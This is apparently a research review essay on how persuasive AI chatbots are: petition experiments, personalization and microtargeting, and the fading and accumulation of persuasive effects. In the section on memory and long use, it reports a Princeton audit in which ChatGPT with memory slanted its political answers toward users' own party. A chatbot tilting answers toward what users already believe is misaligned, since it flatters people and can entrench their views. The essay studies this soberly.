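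Political action is closer to what campaigns want. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects including electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. Conversations with AI, which averaged about seven minutes, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

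These effects are large, but neither experiment included a human persuader or a static appeal, so they don't show that AI persuades better than either. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and often found smaller effects, including some from face-to-face canvassing, but the settings varied too much for a fair comparison.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One supplied facts about the issue, another helped people plan when and how to sign, and a third asked for increasingly specific commitments. A combined strategy let the model choose among all the techniques.

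| Strategy | Increase in petition signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Combined | 23.7 |
| Plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Ask for increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Giving facts was among the best strategies for changing people's opinions of a petition but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign it. In the first experiment, information prompts also changed opinions much more than other prompts did, but had about the same effect on signing. A campaign that chose its chatbot by measuring changes in opinion could therefore choose the wrong one for getting signatures.

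Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. This is weaker evidence than the reversal for the information strategy, because with only eight strategies, their correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The 15 conditions in the first experiment also leave a wide range of possible correlations.

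Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had, which plausibly explains the mismatch. Supporters need a reason to act now more than an argument for the cause. Much of the increase in signing is therefore more like raising turnout than changing minds, so it doesn't conflict with the near-zero effects of late campaigning on vote choice.

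The strategies also differed less in their effects on signing than on opinions. The best strategy produced about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst, while effects on opinions ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 SD. For an easy action like signing a petition, most of the gain seems to come from having a persuasive conversation at all, and choosing a better strategy adds less.

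### Better arguments or more material

AI can persuade people more than humans can in text conversations, but the evidence that it argues more skillfully is much weaker. When AI had to write as little and as slowly as the debaters, it only matched them. The earlier finding that AI and humans were equally persuasive came largely from static texts, where AI has less opportunity to supply more material than a human. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) interprets these results as AI catching up with ordinary persuaders and then overtaking the best ones, but some of that apparent progress may reflect studies moving from short texts to conversations.

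Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general AI capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments test this only roughly, because they used different models in August and November, and the November chatbots always argued against the person's existing view. Grok 4 was used both times, so the other models can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points between the two experiments, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 points behind Grok to 3.8 ahead. All three changes suggest improvement, but each has a margin of error of about five points.

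The November chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 757 words per conversation compared with 614 in August. Even if the newer models were more persuasive, the experiments can't show whether that was because their arguments were better or because they wrote more.

The models that competed with expert humans were also not obviously more persuasive than those in the British experiments. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people about 15 points when told to use facts, while the mostly newer models that faced the experts moved them about 13. This isn't evidence of decline, because the issues differed and the later ones included familiar subjects such as immigration and the monarchy. But it suggests that any recent gains in persuasive skill are small enough for a change of subject to mask.

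Adding more claims would eventually take more time than readers are willing to spend. In the contest with expert humans, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and an increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would take a total of about 114 claims. At the same number of claims per word, that would be about 5,400 words, which take more than 20 minutes to read, while the conversations now last 14 minutes. A model could avoid that limit only by choosing better claims or making them in fewer words, which would require an improvement in argument quality that these experiments have not yet shown.

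## What personalization adds

Choosing claims that suit the listener is one way to make each claim more persuasive. Personalization can mean three things. In microtargeting, a campaign uses personal data to decide which of several finished messages to send each person. A writer or a language model can also compose a new message to fit someone's profile, such as that of a religious woman in her sixties who votes Republican. Or a persuader can ask people why they hold an opinion and answer those reasons, as chatbots do when they rebut the particular evidence someone gives for a conspiracy theory.

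A persuader who has only a profile must guess a person's views from what similar people tend to think, but one who talks with that person can learn their actual views. Tailoring messages to profiles could therefore add very little, even if answering people's own reasons adds a lot.

### Why choosing among messages has a limited gain

Microtargeting helps only so far as different people respond best to different messages:

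gain from targeting = average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message

The invented numbers below show two cases, with younger and older voters in equal numbers.

| Effect in points on a 0–100 agreement scale | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message best for both: message A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Same message best for both: message B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
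| Different messages best: message A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Different messages best: message B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Targeting gains nothing when message A works best on both groups. In that case, younger voters respond more to both messages, so the campaign might do well to contact more of them, but with the same message everyone else gets. When older voters respond better to message B, sending each group its best message moves everyone five points, compared with an average of four from sending A to everybody. A campaign that got the groups backwards would move people only 2.5 points on average, which is worse than not targeting at all.

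Judging by the spread among real advertisements, personalization could add little. In the 2020 presidential race, the effects of advertisements had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Suppose each advertisement's effect also varied between groups of voters, with a standard deviation of another 0.3 points, and a campaign knew which of ten advertisements worked best on each group. If the effects were normally distributed, the best single advertisement would move people about 1.3 points, and showing each group its best advertisement would move them about 1.5. The 0.3 points of variation between groups is a guess, and the gain would shrink towards zero if groups varied less.

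In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that groups usually respond alike. When people with opposing views receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they end up about as far apart as they began. His earlier tests of 2016 campaign advertisements, conducted with Hill and Vavreck, fit this account, though they could have missed modest differences between groups.

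There are probably exceptions, such as Working America's flyers in North Carolina, which seemed to move Black and white voters in opposite directions. But that finding was useful mainly for deciding which voters not to contact.

### Microtargeting against the best single advertisement

Many campaigns already test several advertisements and broadcast the winner, so targeting is only worthwhile if it beats that winner. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison in a 2023 paper, described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about universal basic income or a proposed immigration law, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. They used the results to train a statistical model that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom.

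More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement the model chose for them, the best single advertisement, one picked at random, or only basic information about the policy. The targeted advertisements could be 70% more persuasive than the best single one. This is the strongest evidence for microtargeting because the comparison is fair and the outcome is support for a policy. But if an advertisement moves people two points, a 70% gain adds only 1.4 points.

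Tappin and colleagues also varied the number of personal characteristics used to target messages, from one to four. Using one, such as party affiliation, worked as well as using several. Returns to personal data therefore seem to level off after the first characteristic, which would make large databases of voters' traits less valuable than their sellers suggest.

The advantage also varied a great deal between the two policies, and it was even smaller in a second experiment on a less common campaign situation. Campaigns would struggle to repeat even the better result because, as David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, they rarely get reliable information about how voters' attitudes or votes changed. A shop, by contrast, learns whether its advertisement led to a sale.

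A campaign can match the messenger or the setting to the audience, as well as the message. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, counts all three as targeting and describes research on all three as scarce.

### Writing a message to fit a profile

Choosing among finished messages can't help much if none of them suits a particular voter. Language models avoid this problem by writing a new message for each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked people about their demographic traits and politics and fed the answers to GPT-4, which immediately wrote each person a message of about 200 words. Each message was tailored to the person's own profile, tailored to a false profile, or written to be as persuasive as possible without a profile.

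| Effect on average support (pp) | Generic message | Correct profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average of the four | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Tailoring reduced persuasion on China and NATO by an amount that chance would not easily explain. On digital privacy, tailoring appeared to help, but messages tailored to the wrong profile did just as well, so the benefit did not come from matching the message to the person. We can learn little from the results on renewable energy because support was already very high.

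The average difference between generic and correctly tailored messages across the four issues could be due to chance. The reported figures are consistent with anything from a 3.6-point reduction in the effect from correct tailoring to a 0.8-point increase. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against a large gain, but almost no evidence for or against a gain of half a point.

Giving GPT-4 more information didn't clearly help either. Each extra attribute, up to nine, added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the result is still consistent with a gain of two points from nine attributes instead of one, so it is weaker evidence of levelling off than the point estimate suggests.

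Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why personalization didn't help more. The most persuasive case for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4's predictions of what people with a given profile believe may have been inaccurate. Or its messages may have reflected the typical view of, say, Democrats but not how much Democrats differ, which would make them sound like stereotypes. If either of the last two explanations is right, a better model could make personalization more effective with the same data.

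Participants' impressions are some evidence that the tailoring was poor. People who received a correctly tailored message were only about four percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to think it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the experiment could not show that AI is unable to personalize effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and pointed out that they had tested one model with one style of prompt.

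Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried a different prompt and reached a similar result. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics and opinions
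- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds and introduced no new arguments

People in the control groups read or chatted about board games. Persuasion moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. The deep canvassing prompt in the British experiments also performed poorly.

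GPT-4 also had the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so the direct conversation combined tailoring with interaction, and it still did not clearly beat a generic message. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message. A 41% gain in Argyle and colleagues' study would be about 1.0 to 1.6 points. Most of that range is too small for them to detect reliably, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

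The American experiments also fit Coppock's account. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but within each group the differences between the four approaches were generally not significant. If tailored messages worked much better on, say, liberals than on conservatives, the experiments should have shown it, though some groups were too small to reveal a modest difference.

Only the 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to measure a very small gain. It tested three ways of giving a chatbot personal information:

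1. adding the person's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions
2. training models on earlier conversations labelled with the same information plus nine facts such as age, gender and party
3. using a reward model that had all this information when it chose among possible replies

Together, the personalization methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The combined gain is less than a twentieth of the average conversation's 9.4-point effect. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalization did.

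### Studies that find a larger advantage

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from online debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people to argue for or against propositions such as requiring school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

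People who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data had 81% higher odds (interval 26% to 161%) of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without such data. The average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. Without personal data, GPT-4 had a 22% advantage over the same group of humans, which could be chance. Humans who received the data did no better than those who did not, and their estimated effect was slightly worse.

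GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had personal data, but testing whether the data made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between these two conditions (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this figure came from a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07. The estimated advantage from personal data is 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%.

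The corrected result still favours personalization and is compatible with a large gain, so it should not be counted as a null result. It is also compatible with the tiny gain in the *Science* study. If the two effects really differ, the debate format might explain why. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. Knowing which arguments to use should matter more when a persuader can make only a few than in a nine-minute conversation with room for a dozen claims.

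Psychologists have reported benefits from matching messages to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People who were one SD more extraverted leaned 0.40 SD further towards the extraverts' advertisement. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people instead of 120, the figure was 0.29 SD. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness in either study.

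Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities did not noticeably weaken the effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, likewise found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements tailored to personality.

Part of the apparent benefit of personality matching may come from which features the advertisements describe. An advertisement for extraverts might mention parties and one for introverts might mention privacy, and people may simply prefer the features they would use. In three studies with 618 participants, Xu, Zhou and Zhao found that personality matching had limited and inconsistent effects when the messages could differ in the core features of the product or action they recommended. Political campaigns also have less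 freedom than phone advertisers to choose which features to promote, because they usually have to defend the same policy, such as a tax cut, to everyone.

### How the comparison shapes the result

The choice of comparison group explains much of the disagreement. In the iPhone studies, people compared an advertisement for their own personality with one for the opposite personality, so they could have preferred the matching one because it was good or because the other was unusually bad. In Hackenburg and Margetts's test of NATO messages, those for the correct profile were almost six times as persuasive as those for a false profile, but the generic message was more persuasive than both. A study without the generic message would have shown a large benefit from personalization.

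Other experiments compare a personalized appeal with no appeal. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a preprint by White and colleagues in which personalized conversations with a chatbot raised more money for charity than ordinary conversations about something unrelated. That difference combines the effect of being asked for money with any effect of personalization.

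The studies also measured different outcomes. The iPhone studies measured which advertisement people preferred. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, had people rate how persuasive they found political advertisements that matched their personality to varying degrees. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would move an estimated 2,490 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale. The researchers describe these people as persuaded and note that such numbers could decide an election. But people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their opinion of the candidate, let alone their vote, so 2,490 is not an estimate of votes gained.

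Caffier and colleagues avoided several of these problems by measuring donations and including generic, correctly personalized and falsely personalized appeals in the same experiment. Participants read six short social media posts for different cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Either people or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, and some posts were aimed at one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. The falsely personalized posts were aimed at roughly the reader's opposite, so an older, religious, right-wing man would see a post for young, secular, left-wing women.

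The 658 participants in the first experiment responded worse to false personalization, while the 642 in the second responded better to correct personalization. Tailoring might have helped in the second experiment because its human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a payment for raising the most money, whereas those in the first had academic training in behavioural science. But each effect appeared in only one experiment, so both findings are weak. Participants also saw all six posts on one page, which makes differences in tone more obvious than in ordinary life, and the stake was only ten cents.

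The charity posts and the messages on NATO and China suggest that wrong personalization can do more harm than correct personalization does good. Suppose correct tailoring adds 0.4 points, as in the *Science* study, and false tailoring subtracts 3.1, the average across the four issues that Hackenburg and Margetts tested. A campaign would then need correct profiles for nearly 90% of its audience to break even. The calculation is rough, because it combines two very different experiments and because real databases usually get some of a person's traits right. Still, a campaign that buys guesses about voters' traits could easily do worse than one that sends everyone its best message.

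### Answering a person's own reasons

People can hold the same opinion for different reasons, and demographic data reveal little about which reason matters to whom. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, Velez, Liu and Clifford (2025) used language models to ask people about an issue they felt strongly about and identify the belief they described as central to their view. The models then gave each person a factual argument against that belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo text.

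In two experiments, both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. But arguments against the central belief changed people's overall attitude more, and for longer. This helps explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without changing the opinion it seems to support, and may also help explain why messages about Donald Trump's failings barely changed overall opinion of him.

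The result is promising for personalization but doesn't establish how much it adds over the best generic argument, because the comparison was with an argument about something the person hadn't brought up. An argument that works well on average probably tested well because it addresses a belief that many people consider central, so it would be harder to beat.

The *Science* study seems to point the other way, since one of its methods gave the chatbot people's written reasons in advance and gained less than a point. But the chatbots without those reasons could still respond to whatever people told them during the conversation, so the experiment measured the benefit of knowing someone's reasons a few minutes early rather than the benefit of answering them.

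In those experiments, conversation had an advantage of roughly three or four points over static text. Some of that advantage may come from the extra material in a long conversation. Unless that material made people less open to persuasion, answering their own reasons added at most about three or four points. This benefit could be several times what demographic tailoring adds, or close to nothing.

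A chatbot might also respond to signals that people don't choose to give. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The average gain was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07.

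With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large. The researchers also changed the instructions and the data at the same time, so the instruction to think about tone may have been enough to produce the effect. When the chatbot had the measurements, it asked fewer questions and made more statements. Other experiments suggest that this could increase persuasion regardless of a person's heart rate.

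### Memory and long use

Nearly all these experiments gave the persuader a handful of facts about a stranger. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have told it about their job, health, family and worries. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-obtain information or repeated contact might change attitudes more than their brief tailoring did. So the returns to demographic data level off early, but this may not be true of a long personal history.

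*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton researchers from the Algorithms+Elections Project, measured how such a history changes a chatbot's political answers. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer to a question twice. Two AI models from different companies, which were not told whether memory was on, then rated how far each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans.

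Turning on memory moved ChatGPT's answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point rating scale. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since memory made no substantial difference to their sources or tone. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

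Some answers changed much more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on. An Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug prices got an answer that leaned towards the Democrats with memory off and a neutral answer with memory on. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting doesn't change, so two striking examples can't show how often memory causes such large changes.

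The audit measured the slant of the answers, not changes in users' opinions, so it does not show that memory makes a chatbot more persuasive. The answers leaned slightly towards what users already thought, which would tend to keep their views the same, whereas the chatbot in the experiments usually argued for something the person did not yet believe. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths have a related worry about a feedback loop in which agreeable answers make people increasingly confident in their views.

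A persuader with the same memory would instead have to use it to find considerations that might move a particular person away from their current view. Users might also trust a familiar chatbot more than they trust the strangers and unfamiliar systems in these experiments, which could increase its influence even if its arguments were no better tailored. The Princeton audit shows that a widely used chatbot can adjust its political answers to the person asking without anyone instructing it to persuade.

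## How quickly persuasive effects fade and whether repetition adds up

A campaign that persuades someone in September needs the effect to last until election day, or it has to persuade that person again. The effect of repeated messages therefore depends on how persuasive each one is at first and how fast its effect fades.

### Television advertising

In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the Texas governor Rick Perry in early 2006. They randomly assigned when the advertisements began in 18 media markets and how much television airtime each market got, and interviewers phoned voters every day. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, television improved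 Perry's standing by 4.7 percentage points in the weeks it aired. The estimated effect on opinion the following week was −0.2 points. J-PAL calculates that the advertising cost less than $5 for each voter it moved, but little of the effect remained a week or two later.

The effects of television don't always fade this completely. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports a large field experiment in the 2014 race for Texas governor. Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn combined several kinds of outreach and found some lasting effects on attitudes towards the candidate.

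Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how quickly the effects of political advertising fade by matching survey interviews to daily records of the advertising in each respondent's area. Daily records can show whether an effect disappears in one day or in six, which weekly averages can't. They used about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential election and 3,002 from the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. They estimated that half of an effect disappeared in about four days in the presidential race and in one to two days in the 2006 races.

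Nobody randomized this advertising, so the estimates are less secure than those from Texas. But the advertisements had no apparent effect on people who never watched television news, which suggests that the effects Hill and colleagues found weren't just due to other campaign activity. Votes showed the same pattern as the surveys. Per viewing, advertisements from the last day of the 2000 campaign had about 28 times as much effect on county results as those from the previous six weeks. A short-lived change of opinion can therefore change a vote if it happens shortly before the election.

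The estimated half-life depends heavily on the assumed shape of the decay curve. For the same presidential data, one curve gave a half-life of two days and another gave 11 days. The curves that fitted best fell steeply at first and then flattened, leaving a small part of the effect after six weeks.

Hill and colleagues also simulated a six-week campaign in which one candidate's advertisements reached each household twice a day and the opponent's reached it once. In a presidential race, one day of this advantage raised the candidate's vote share by about 0.5 points that day, and all six weeks raised it by 2.9 points on election day. In the lower races, one day raised it by 2.5 points and all six weeks by only 2.6, because nearly all the effect of the earlier advertising had worn off. Hill and colleagues therefore conclude that advertising in such races wins votes only temporarily.

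### Arguments and conversations

Longer messages often have longer-lasting effects. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the effect lasted at least a month. Deep canvassing has also changed attitudes for months.

The best-known durable effect of AI persuasion comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over several turns. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

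Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the procedure in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second, the conversation lowered belief by 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The researchers asked about belief only right after the conversation, so these experiments confirm the immediate effect but not its durability. A study supported by ADL, a Jewish civil-rights organization, does report a durable reduction (ADL, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

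In November 2026, the AI Trials Observatory, a running review of randomized trials by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, put the average reduction in conspiracy beliefs at 0.45 SD across nine trials. The original experiments had found reductions of 0.79 and 1.15 SD. Effects in later trials may be weaker, but the size of an effect in SDs also depends on which SD is used. Everyone in *Just the Facts* began as a believer, so their first answers had an SD of only about 15 points, and a 13-point reduction came to 0.88 SD. With an SD of 30, the same reduction would be 0.44 SD. The Observatory's average doesn't measure how long the effects last.

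Effects on political opinions have faded faster than those on conspiracy beliefs. A simple way to compare follow-ups at different times is to assume exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion every day:

effect after t days = immediate effect × 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)

If 40% of an effect remains after 30 days, the half-life is 30 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.4, or about 23 days.

The table shows the results of this formula for four sets of experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their British conversations about policy after a month, and Lin and colleagues followed up their American conversations about presidential candidates after about six weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a side experiment in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced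 view. Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted 2,782 people from their contest between AI and human persuaders.

| Persuasion | Immediate effect | Time to follow-up | Share remaining | Half-life if decay is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policies | about 9 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 20 to 24 days |
| Chatbots on American candidates | 2.9 points | about 41 days | 34% | 26 days |
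| Chatbot favouring social media | 0.17 SD | 3 weeks | 60% | 29 days |
| AI in the contest with humans | 12.9 points | median 10 months | 14% | about 110 days |
| Humans in the same contest | 7.3 points | median 10 months | 5% | too uncertain |

The first three half-lives are similar, but the one for AI after ten months is far longer. With a half-life of 23 days, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still measured 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Either decay slows after the first weeks or part of the effect is permanent. Hill and colleagues' best-fitting curves flattened in the same way. The evidence for a lasting effect is weak because the interval comes close to zero, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the one-month figures come from different issues and models.

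Some kinds of effects did not last at all. In the charity experiment, people got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

The share of a persuasive effect that remains also depends on what happens to the comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) followed 375 people, some of whom had discussed a misconception with an AI while others had a neutral conversation. The gap between the two groups changed considerably over two months, and about 62% of that change came from movement in the neutral group. A persuasive effect can therefore appear to fade because the comparison group adopts the same view, even if the people who were persuaded haven't changed their minds back.

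### How decay limits repetition

A campaign that repeats its message adds a new effect while the earlier ones are fading. If each dose has the same immediate effect, the total just after the latest one is:

total after n doses = single-dose effect × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the share of an effect that survives from one dose to the next. With a half-life of 23 days and one dose a week, r is 0.81. As n grows, rⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about five times the effect of a single dose. At that level, each week's decay offsets the new dose.

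The table compares this case with two others. In one, each dose has 10% less immediate effect than the last because people have heard the argument before. In the other, all doses are equally strong, but 15% of each effect never fades, roughly the share of AI's persuasive effect that remained after ten months. The rest fades at a rate that leaves 40% of each dose's total effect after 30 days.

| Total effect, in multiples of a single dose | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
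|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doses, effects fade completely | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each dose 10% weaker, effects fade completely | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Equal doses, 15% of each effect is permanent | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 11.2 |

With equal doses, a lasting remainder makes almost no difference to the total in the first two months, so an eight-week experiment could not detect it. After a year, it more than doubles the total. The total would then keep growing by 0.15 of a dose every week until people reached the end of the opinion scale, so decay alone would no longer cap it.

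But the lasting effects of repeated messages can't add up indefinitely if the arguments become less persuasive. If each message has 10% less effect than the last, all of them together have at most ten times the first one's immediate effect. If 15% of that lasts, the total lasting effect is at most 1.5 times the first message's immediate effect. Long-run influence would then depend on whether the persuader kept finding new arguments that worked as well as the old ones.

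With weekly doses, the total effect levels off at five times that of a single dose, but this doesn't limit how persuasive each message can be. Messages twice as strong would double the total. Daily doses would raise the total to about 33 times the effect of a single dose if each worked as well as a weekly one, which seems unlikely. If the effects had a half-life of four days, as in the presidential advertising, the total from weekly doses would level off at only 1.4 times the effect of a single dose.

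Experiments suggest that it is optimistic to assume every exposure to a message adds the same effect. In 1979, Cacioppo and Petty reported experiments in which students heard the same message one, three or five times. Agreement first rose with repetition and then fell, as listeners began to argue back. The effects of new information may not add up well either. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell in which people learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week. Their rating of the candidate each week depended mostly on the latest position, even though they had kept a running impression of the earlier ones.

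Neither experiment used AI, which can vary its arguments and respond to objections. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an effect. In a study by Velez and colleagues, the effects of covert persuasion by a chatbot did not clearly build up over eight weeks, but participants rarely encountered the message.

### Whether stronger effects last longer

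Under exponential decay, a stronger message's effect has the same half-life as a weaker one's but takes longer to fade to any given level. With a half-life of 23 days, a three-point effect falls below one point after about 36 days, a six-point effect after 59 and a twelve-point effect after 82. Each doubling of the immediate effect adds another 23 days, so strengthening a message has diminishing returns for how long its effect lasts.

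The experiments with AI are consistent with strong and weak effects fading at the same rate. The 2.9-point effect on American candidate preferences and the nine-point effect on British policy opinions kept similar shares of their initial size after a month or so. If the effect of the human persuaders in the ten-month follow-up had shrunk by the same proportion as AI's, about 1.1 points would have remained. The estimate was 0.4 points, but its interval, from −1.1 to 1.9, includes 1.1, so we can't tell whether AI's effect was proportionally more durable.

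Larger initial effects don't always last longer. In Hill and colleagues' advertising data, the initial effect was five times larger in down-ballot races than in the presidential race, but it faded faster. They suggest that voters who care little about a race answer with whatever they heard most recently, so their answers change easily and soon change back. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

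### What might make an effect last

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes last longer when people think hard about the arguments. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman on urban growth in which most of the effect of strong arguments had faded after three weeks. The effect lasted only among the few people who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through. Because researchers can't randomly assign this trait, these people may also differ from others in other ways that affect how long they remember an argument.

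*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on whether reflective conversations with an AI make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was as large after two weeks as immediately afterwards. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of about half, and an effect with the 23-day half-life seen for political opinions would lose only 35% in that time. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a durable effect from one that fades at that rate. Two weeks is also the longest follow-up in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had only 47 participants by then.

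Some evidence suggests that careful thinking is not decisive in making persuasion last. AI's long, rapid replies probably gave people less chance to examine each claim than human persuaders' short replies did, so if careful thinking were decisive, the AI's effects should have faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this, but the test is weak because their estimate of the human effect is uncertain.

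New information might also help effects last. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning cut the reduction in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8, but replacing the conversation with a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect. So evidence mattered more than the conversation, at least for immediate persuasion. Costello and colleagues did not follow these groups over time, so the idea that evidence also makes the change last is a conjecture. Facts can't be essential to every lasting change, since personal stories had lasting effects in deep canvassing while arguments alone had none.

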